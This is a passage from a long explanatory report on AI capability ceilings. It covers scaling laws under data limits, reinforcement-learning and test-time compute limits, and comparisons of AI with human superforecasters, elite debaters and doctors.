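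The limits in the table come from the training methods, not the text. Kim and colleagues showed this by training a single new model on a mixture of the original text and extra text generated by eight models. The new model had only 300 million parameters but reached a loss of 3.36, below the supposed limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size. Even 3.17 is far above the error floor for web text. When the team extrapolated to unlimited text, all three methods they compared approached a loss of about 1.9.

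A poor training setting can also make one type of model look better than another. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models did better when text was scarce. The paper found the same with the usual weight decay. On 100 million tokens, the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With stronger weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42, so most of the difference had come from the setting. Hiding random words during ordinary training still helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

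How much can a model gain from repeating the same text? Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, extended the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to answer this:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η·D′)^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of fresh tokens, and D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens. The factor η is the value of a repeated token relative to a fresh one. It starts at 1 and falls as repetition continues, so the total benefit has a limit. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the fitted formula implies that unlimited repetition is worth at most about 11 times the original text in fresh tokens for a 50-million-parameter model, but only about 4 times for a 600-million-parameter model. Paraphrasing works better than repetition for the smallest models and worse for larger ones.

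The formula also shows which resource limits a model. If the term with N is the largest reducible part of the loss, a larger model would help most. If the term with D is the largest and repeating the existing text further would help little, the model needs new text. The fit covers models with up to 600 million parameters, so its predictions for today's largest models are extrapolations.

Better synthetic text could raise the limit. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes SynPro, a method that generates new training text from a fixed collection of human-written text. For models with 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, SynPro gave better results than training on the same amount of fresh human text.

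To test whether a shortage of text causes a plateau, researchers can compare a model trained on half of the text with one trained on all of it, as in the steps for the review classifier. They can also compare the loss on the training text with the loss on new text. If the training loss keeps falling while the loss on new text rises, the model has begun to memorise, a problem that *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) traces to many passes over the same text. Researchers can then try stronger weight decay first, since it costs less than collecting more text.

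## Where do language models level off as training compute grows?

Language models trained with the same amount of compute can score very differently on the same test, because developers use different data and different post-training (the later stages that prepare a model for use). Their average score is therefore a poor guide to what a compute budget can achieve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the best scores that developers reliably reach at each budget.

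### The best scores at each compute budget

The team combined about 5,000 existing test results with about 2,400 models that it tested itself. Many of the existing results came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. The models date from 2022 to March 2026. For each of six benchmarks, the team fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b·z)))

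Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve and y₀ + L is the highest. The constants a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply.

The fitting method aims to place the curve so that about 98% of models fall below it. It penalises a model above the curve by 0.98 times its distance from the curve, and a model below by 0.02 times its distance. With 100 models, two above the curve pull it up as strongly (2 × 0.98) as the other 98 pull it down (98 × 0.02). The team didn't use the highest score at each budget because one odd model can distort it. For example, Benchmaxx, built on a base model with about 1 billion parameters, scored 83% on BBH, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%.

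The curves give these scores at 10^24 FLOPs, about one five-hundredth of the largest known training run:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at 10^24 FLOPs | Did the curve hold over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Rose early, then settled |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning puzzles | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions on many academic subjects | 56.3% | Yes |
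| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42.4% | Yes |

To test whether the curves held over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted a curve to each period and checked it against models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This margin is fairly loose, since it allows 4% of newer models to score above the curve instead of the intended 2%. But the result suggests that better training methods did little to raise the best scores on these benchmarks at a given compute budget.

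In mathematics, newer models beat the old curve more often. The exceptions continued among models released after March 2025, mostly at the high-compute end.

### Why size matters more for stored facts

A second fit used a model's number of parameters and its release date instead of its compute. It shows how the best scores of models with 13 billion parameters changed between the earliest and latest dates in the data:

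| Benchmark | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Models of this size went from failing almost every hard mathematics problem to solving nearly all of them. But on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, they still got about half of the questions wrong, and larger models remained clearly better.

A likely reason is that a model can reuse a method but has to store each fact separately. A model that knows how to solve quadratic equations can solve millions of them, and it can check its work by writing out more steps. More steps rarely help if the question is about a compound's melting point and the model never stored it. Suppose a network can store 2 bits per parameter and a typical fact takes 50 bits. A model with 13 billion parameters can then store at most about 500 million facts, and one ten times as large can store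 about 5 billion. Most of the additional facts are rare, so scores should rise slowly over a wide range of model sizes, as with the rare patterns described earlier.

Post-training also does much less for knowledge than for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found that models with only pre-training already scored close to the best on MMLU-Pro, but far below the best in mathematics and instruction following, where post-training brought the largest gains.

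The leading commercial models follow a similar pattern. Their scores on a difficult subset of GPQA rose clearly with training compute, but their scores on two mathematics tests did not. On an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, more compute eventually brought little or no gain on five of six benchmarks. The exception was MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro.

However, size still predicts mathematics scores in the second fit. For the latest period, its coefficient is larger for mathematics (0.76) than for MMLU-Pro (0.47). If the fit uses natural logarithms, doubling the size of a 13-billion-parameter model would raise its mathematics score from 94% to about 96% and its MMLU-Pro score from 52% to about 60%. The gain in points is much smaller in mathematics, but it would remove about 40% of the remaining errors, compared with 17% on MMLU-Pro. Small models already score close to the maximum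 on this mathematics test, so it can no longer measure much of the advantage of larger ones.

These benchmarks give the model only the question, so it must answer from what it learned in training. A search tool could supply facts the model lacks and reduce the advantage of larger models.

### Two estimates for the same mathematics test

The figures of 0.94 and 0.54 for hard mathematics seem to conflict. With 10^24 FLOPs, a developer could train a 13-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens, so both figures could describe the same model.

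The difference comes mainly from when the models were released. The 0.54 comes from a curve that relates scores to compute alone, regardless of release date. The paper doesn't specify which models this curve includes, but the curves for separate periods stop in March 2025. The 0.94 comes from the fit with a time trend, which also includes the newer models the team tested, and it applies to the latest date in the data.

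Pooling models from different dates makes little difference when the best scores hardly change over time, as on GPQA. In mathematics, the best score of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 0.03 to 0.94, and pooling mixes several generations of training methods. The 0.54 is therefore out of date as an estimate of what 10^24 FLOPs can achieve, and it was never an upper limit.

The two fits also measure scale differently. Developers can train a small model on far more than 13 trillion tokens. Training the same 13-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens would take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOPs.

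The 0.94 lies at the very end of a fitted time trend, where few models constrain it, and it may be too high because some models may have seen the test problems during training. Zhang and colleagues looked for leaked questions in a newer competition, AIME 2025, and found no clear evidence of inflated scores. But they compared those scores with scores on a subset of the older MATH problems, so the check can't rule out leaks from MATH itself.

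### What public test results can't show

A developer that can afford more compute may also have better data and more experienced staff, and the curve doesn't separate their effects from the effect of compute. Many of the models are also closely related. Nearly 200 of the leaderboard models from early 2025 were versions of a single base model, Llama 3 8B.

The compute figure counts only pre-training. If two developers start from the same base model and one uses much more compute for post-training, both models are plotted at the same compute. Part of the rise in mathematics may therefore come from post-training.

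Zhang and colleagues describe the curves as a summary of released models. A better training method could raise scores at the same compute, as one did in mathematics. The S-shape also has to level off, because no score can exceed 100%. Where the data end before the curve flattens, the fitted top is an extrapolation, like the fitted error floors described earlier.

### Can compute predict a benchmark score?

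Pre-training loss usually falls smoothly as compute grows, but benchmark scores don't always improve as smoothly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 tasks (39%) had scores that followed a simple curve as pre-training loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got steadily worse, or showed no clear trend.

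Small changes to an experiment could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but improved smoothly in another's. The two groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models were too similar in loss, while the other group found one across a wider range of models.

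Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. The team, at Apple, trained its own models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy directly from compute, without using the loss as an intermediate step:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero. Suppose α is 0.3 and a model starts at 6% accuracy. Each tenfold increase in compute then halves the left-hand side, which is the same as taking the square root of the accuracy:

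| Training compute | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | – |
| 10 | 25% | 19 points |
| 100 | 50% | 25 points |
| 1,000 | 71% | 21 points |
| 10,000 | 84% | 13 points |

The gains grow at first and then shrink, so this simple formula can produce an S-shaped curve.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. The error was half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Methods that first predicted the loss and then converted it into accuracy had errors about three times as large, because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second.

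The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the architecture, the data and the number of tokens per parameter fixed, and they left out results close to random guessing. When they trained models on ordinary web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Lourie and colleagues showed that trends can change when such conditions vary. A developer can therefore often predict the scores of the next model in a controlled series, but a trend from one series may not apply to another.

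The successful predictions also covered only a factor of 6.7 in compute, which is a little over one year of growth in frontier training compute at the recent rate of fivefold a year. The formula can't show where accuracy levels off, because it assumes that accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows. The paper includes a version with a limit below 100% for benchmarks with wrong or ambiguous answers.

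### The limits of reinforcement learning

Much of language models' progress in mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study how scores grow with this kind of training. In most experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems they had set aside.

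They fitted this formula:

score = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the limit that the score approaches, and C is the compute spent on this stage. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. Suppose R0 is 0.2 and A is 0.6:

| Compute, as a multiple of Cmid | Score if B = 1 | Score if B = 2 |
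|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.240 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.560 |
| 9 | 0.560 | 0.595 |
| 99 | 0.596 | 0.600 |

With B at 1, the model reaches 0.56 at nine times Cmid. With B at 2, it gets there at three times Cmid, but the limit is the same. A change to the training method can therefore raise the limit, speed up the approach to it, or both. Khatri and colleagues found the following:

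| Change | Effect on the limit A | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| A different loss formula (CISPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher | Somewhat faster |
| More precise arithmetic in the final layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 | Not the main effect |
| Allowing longer solutions | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems in each training step | Higher | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Much higher | Faster |
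| Continuous generation of new solutions during training | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of averaging the loss or scaling the rewards | Little change | Modest |

A small difference in how numbers are rounded can look like a limit on what more compute can achieve. The software that generates solutions and the software that trains the model round numbers slightly differently, so they compute different probabilities for the same token. The training method relies on the ratio of those two probabilities. Using 32-bit numbers in the final layer reduced the mismatch and raised the limit by nine percentage points.

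These effects don't simply add up. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one method, then reversed them one at a time. Most reversals barely changed the limit. For example, going back to the older loss formula gave a similar limit and mainly slowed training. Three identical runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the limit, A, so smaller differences may be chance. The evidence on the choice of problems is mixed. Dropping problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the limit in a first test, but the paper's summary lists such selection among the changes that mainly affect speed.

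The formula, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run, closely predicted its scores up to 100,000. But this only doubled the compute, so A is still an extrapolation. A also applies to only one model, one training method and one set of problems. The best method had a limit of 0.61 with the 8-billion-parameter model. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and had a much higher limit, so the task ceiling was well above 0.61.

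### New abilities or better use of old ones?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at using abilities it already has, the base model limits what this training can achieve. If it adds abilities, the limit may be much further away. Researchers usually test this by giving the base model and the version trained with reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem, then counting the problems each solves at least once. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up when both had enough attempts.

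*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same with a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the share solved in a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%.

They also measured how much the training had changed the model's choices. They let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain.

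The later replacements were harder to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points cut accuracy to 4.5%. So the trained model seems to have learned when a check is useful, as well as many less visible choices of wording.

One result suggests that training may have added something. With 256 attempts, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, clearly more than the trained model alone, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices may be useful even on problems that it can't solve itself. It may fail on those problems partly because its solutions have become too similar to each other.

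There is a simple reason why ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with new kinds of problem. It usually compares each solution with the other solutions to the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If every solution to a problem fails, all the rewards are zero, so the advantages are zero too and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and writes 16 solutions per training step will fail on all 16 in about 98% of steps.

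Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this with a curriculum. They first gave the model 256 attempts at each problem to find the ones it could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. They trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these, then used reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this whole process three times. Across five models and three mathematics tests, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it fell by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the gain. But the experiment shows that the base model's limit can be moved, and that a few examples may be enough to do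 it.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can add abilities without such help. A model practises simple steps it can already do, then combines them into solutions the base model never produced. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If practice raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. This is a new ability on one definition, because the base model would almost never have found the solution, but on another the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

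Counting successes within 256 attempts can't show which description is better. It misses solutions that the base model would find only once in a million tries, and it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Some researchers therefore check the reasoning as well as the answer, and their studies have been more favourable to reinforcement learning.

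Current evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning on small models mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, though longer training, easier intermediate problems or outside examples can sometimes extend them. Even if it only improved reliability, scores could still rise a lot. The 4-billion-parameter model solved about 19% of the AIME problems on its first attempt but 61% within 256 attempts, so it could triple its single-attempt score without solving any new problems.

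### Compute at test time

A score also depends on how much compute the model may use during the test. Models that reason in writing or use tools need tokens to work through a problem, and most tests stop them at some limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied how much these limits matter. The team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models much larger budgets than usual and let them submit several answers. The last column below converts the average gains to a common scale:

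| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
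| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the largest budget, and their scores look almost flat only because the budget grew so little. On HealthBench, scores barely rose even with a budget about 600 times as large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, which is compatible with these figures because it starts from 1 million tokens, well below the upper end of the usual range.

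The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, because a model received credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later gave a different one. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from a larger budget was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Few users could provide such feedback on a hard question, but software tests and proof checkers can provide it automatically.

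Test-time limits can make progress from training look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets and solved harder problems with them. A small budget stops these models early and hides part of their lead. Similarly, Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts at programming tests helped models more if they had been trained with more compute. On AIME, however, extra attempts erased the trained model's lead over the untrained one.

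To tell whether more training compute still helps, researchers should therefore compare models over the same wide range of test-time budgets. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget, AISI treats that score as a lower bound on what the model can do. A score can also level off for different reasons. In a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off before using all 100 million tokens allowed. The older model seems to have reached the limit of its abilities, while the newer one had completed most of the steps.

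## How far above human performance do the ceilings lie?

Chess programs are far better than any human player. Whether AI can get as far ahead on other tasks depends on how much room those tasks leave for improvement on the best human performance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many tasks leave very little. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

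### The claim about unavoidable error

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute computers' lead over people in chess mainly to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most real-world work. In many other fields, they expect randomness in the events themselves to cause a high "irreducible error", and they believe people already perform close to that limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They admit that their predictions need to be more precise, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. They conclude that if AI systems are not much more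 capable than people who use AI, people can keep control of the systems far more easily.

The argument needs two things to be true: the error floor must be high, and people must be near it. The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, keeps these apart. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has probability p given the available information, and a forecaster says q, then on average

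Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the floor and the second is the reducible error. If one candidate has a 60% chance of winning given the polls, the floor is 0.24. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25, so even a perfect forecaster would score only 0.01 better. But p depends on the available information, just as the Bayes error of the blood test depends on which tests the patient takes. If better data moved the probability to either 90% or 10%, the floor would fall to 0.09.

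*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that people often mistake a human limit for an unavoidable one. Its main example is predicting protein shapes, where human efforts levelled off at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. It also cites mathematical proof. These cases show that a long human plateau can lie far below the ceiling. They are weaker evidence about elections, because neither task involves much randomness. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and a theorem is either true or false.

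Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can be more intelligent than people who use AI. The reply also objects to this comparison, because any improvement in AI makes those people more capable too. Someone who copies a chess program's moves plays as well as the program. The predictions about forecasting and persuasion are easier to test because they allow the people only simple tools.

### Forecasting

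ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that models had been improving by about 0.015 Brier points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117, and a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. The superforecasters were still 0.017 points ahead, and the institute expected models to catch up around November 2026.

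AI systems may have matched superforecasters earlier. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

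ForecastBench's dataset questions come from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts, and its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In preliminary results, seventeen AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, a first for an AI system. However, the margins of error overlapped widely, and the institute considers the results more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead.

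The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It also points to trials in which teams beat individuals. This weakens the claim of parity and also means that the individuals were not at the limit of what people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

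The forecasting website Metaculus compares teams on live questions. Each season, its professional forecasters, known as Pros, answer some of the same questions as AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the best bots, combined into a team, against the team of Pros:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
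| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A score of zero means a tie. The score is logarithmic, so −20 on a yes-or-no question means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. By summer 2026, the difference had almost disappeared. The p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could have a modest real advantage. Individual Pros still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

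People and machines can tie without both having reached the floor. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, and a forecaster who copies it will do fairly well. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. They may therefore appear equal partly because both follow the same prices.

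Combining the market price with another forecast is one way to test whether the price is already at the floor. If an event has a true probability of 30%, and one forecaster says 40% while another says 20%, both have avoidable error, and their average has none. If two forecasts were already perfect given the same information, averaging them could not improve on either. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the market consensus on a set of heavily traded questions. But a combination of the two beat the consensus alone, so the market had not reached the floor on those questions.

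*AI Forecasting in 2026*, a summary of research by Metaculus and others, describes an experiment that also suggests room for improvement. The 991 participants became 24% to 28% more accurate when they could consult an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, an older model. This is only indirect evidence about trained teams, which have less to gain from a mediocre assistant.

The Brier score does limit how far anyone can pull ahead. In the same summary, the superforecasters score 0.081 in October 2025, whereas a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the superforecasters had removed about two thirds of the error that total ignorance would leave. A system that knew the future would score 0, but nobody knows how much of the remaining 0.081 can be removed with the information available at the time. Small differences can still be valuable, because a forecaster that is slightly better than the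 market on thousands of questions could make a lot of money.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) says he has found no decisive refutation of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim and treats forecasting as a test of it. If AI levels off near the best human forecasters, human performance may be close to the limit in other fields too. If AI keeps getting better at forecasting, it could also keep improving at persuasion or research. Alexander expects a fairly clear answer within a year or two.

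In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) expects AI forecasters to keep improving, because some of their current weaknesses look easy to fix. For example, they can't open some web pages that people can read, and they are sometimes overconfident. De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds AI forecasters, but wrote in 2025 that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

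*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a July 2026 newsletter, predicts that AI will become only slightly better than people at forecasting. Its author had worked on a study of American football games, baseball games and film revenues, in which prediction markets barely beat polls and very simple statistical models. If a game between two good teams is nearly a coin toss, extra intelligence can barely improve the forecast. But the author considers forecasting unusual, and expects AI to become vastly better than people at most other things.

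Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) describes AI as equal to or better than the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Much less is known about how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since no AI system has clearly outperformed the best human teams. But AI systems matched those teams only in 2026, so it is too early to tell whether their performance has plateaued at the human level.

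### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion gives less support to the idea that people are near the limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

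The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After coaching, 43 of them returned for a second experiment. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

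| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Top tenth of the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 points |
| AI without these limits | About 13 to 14 points |

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI's lead therefore seems to come from giving more information in the same conversation. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

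This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who name speed as a real human limitation. But they thought it mattered in few areas, and here it mattered in a written argument. Of the 275 people whose results the team analysed individually, even the most persuasive was about four points behind the average AI.

The human limit in text conversations was clearly below the task ceiling. Nobody knows where that ceiling is, but there must be one because the rating scale stops at 100. The AI's advantage was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 points among those who started out fairly supportive. Supporters had less room to move up the scale, which may explain part of this difference.

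None of this directly tests the prediction about self-interest, because changing a survey answer doesn't require people to give anything up. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer in their last experiment, where the AI raised more than three times as much real money for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did. But people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this point about an earlier study in which participants could give up a £20 bonus. They doubt that such tests show whether AI could talk people into something dangerous. A better test would measure choices that go against people's interests and that they later regret, which would be difficult to do ethically.

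Persuasion also depends on the setting. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by the equivalent of about one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21. A model's success in a focused debate is therefore weak evidence of how well it can persuade people in everyday use.

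In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether more compute makes models more persuasive. They showed about 26,000 people messages written by 24 models of very different sizes. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' ability to write coherently and stay on topic could explain this advantage, and the best models already did both almost perfectly.

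That apparent ceiling was found with single messages. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by many of the same researchers, tested conversations between people and 19 models. A tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. The earlier plateau was therefore partly due to the single-message format, much as a short token limit can hide a model's ability on a difficult test.

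The leading models also still differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven of them in experiments with 19,145 people, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The models were more persuasive overall than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. The weaker models can't be at the ceiling, since another model has already done better on the same task.

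### Diagnosis

Narayanan and Kapoor didn't make a prediction about medical diagnosis, but it is a good test of the broader idea that trained people are already near the limit. Diagnosis involves real uncertainty, and doctors train for years. In October 2026, Microsoft published a comparison between generalist doctors and its AI system MAI-DxO in the journal *Science*. Both worked through simulated cases, deciding which questions to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft AI (2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, reports these results:

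| Cases | AI system | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

On the hard cases, the doctors could use reference materials and still made almost four times as many mistakes as the AI. They could therefore have avoided most of their errors with information available in the simulation, so generalist doctors were not near the ceiling on these cases.

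The comparison has its own limits. The hard cases came from a journal that publishes them because they are instructive, and many belong to a specialty. A generalist would normally refer such patients, so a group of specialists would be a closer match for the trained teams in Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions. Published cases also usually end with an established diagnosis. In a real clinic, some patients recover or stop coming before anyone finds out what was wrong, and no system could be sure of diagnosing them correctly.

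The AI's score doesn't show where the ceiling is either, because the remaining 17% of errors on the hard cases could come from weak reasoning, from tests that the system didn't order, or from cases with more than one defensible answer. Doctors would have to review each mistake to find the cause, as physicists did with apparent failures on physics benchmarks.

### Life outcomes

The best evidence for a high error floor comes from attempts to predict people's lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children since birth. Teams received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected up to the time the child was nine. They used these to predict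 six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

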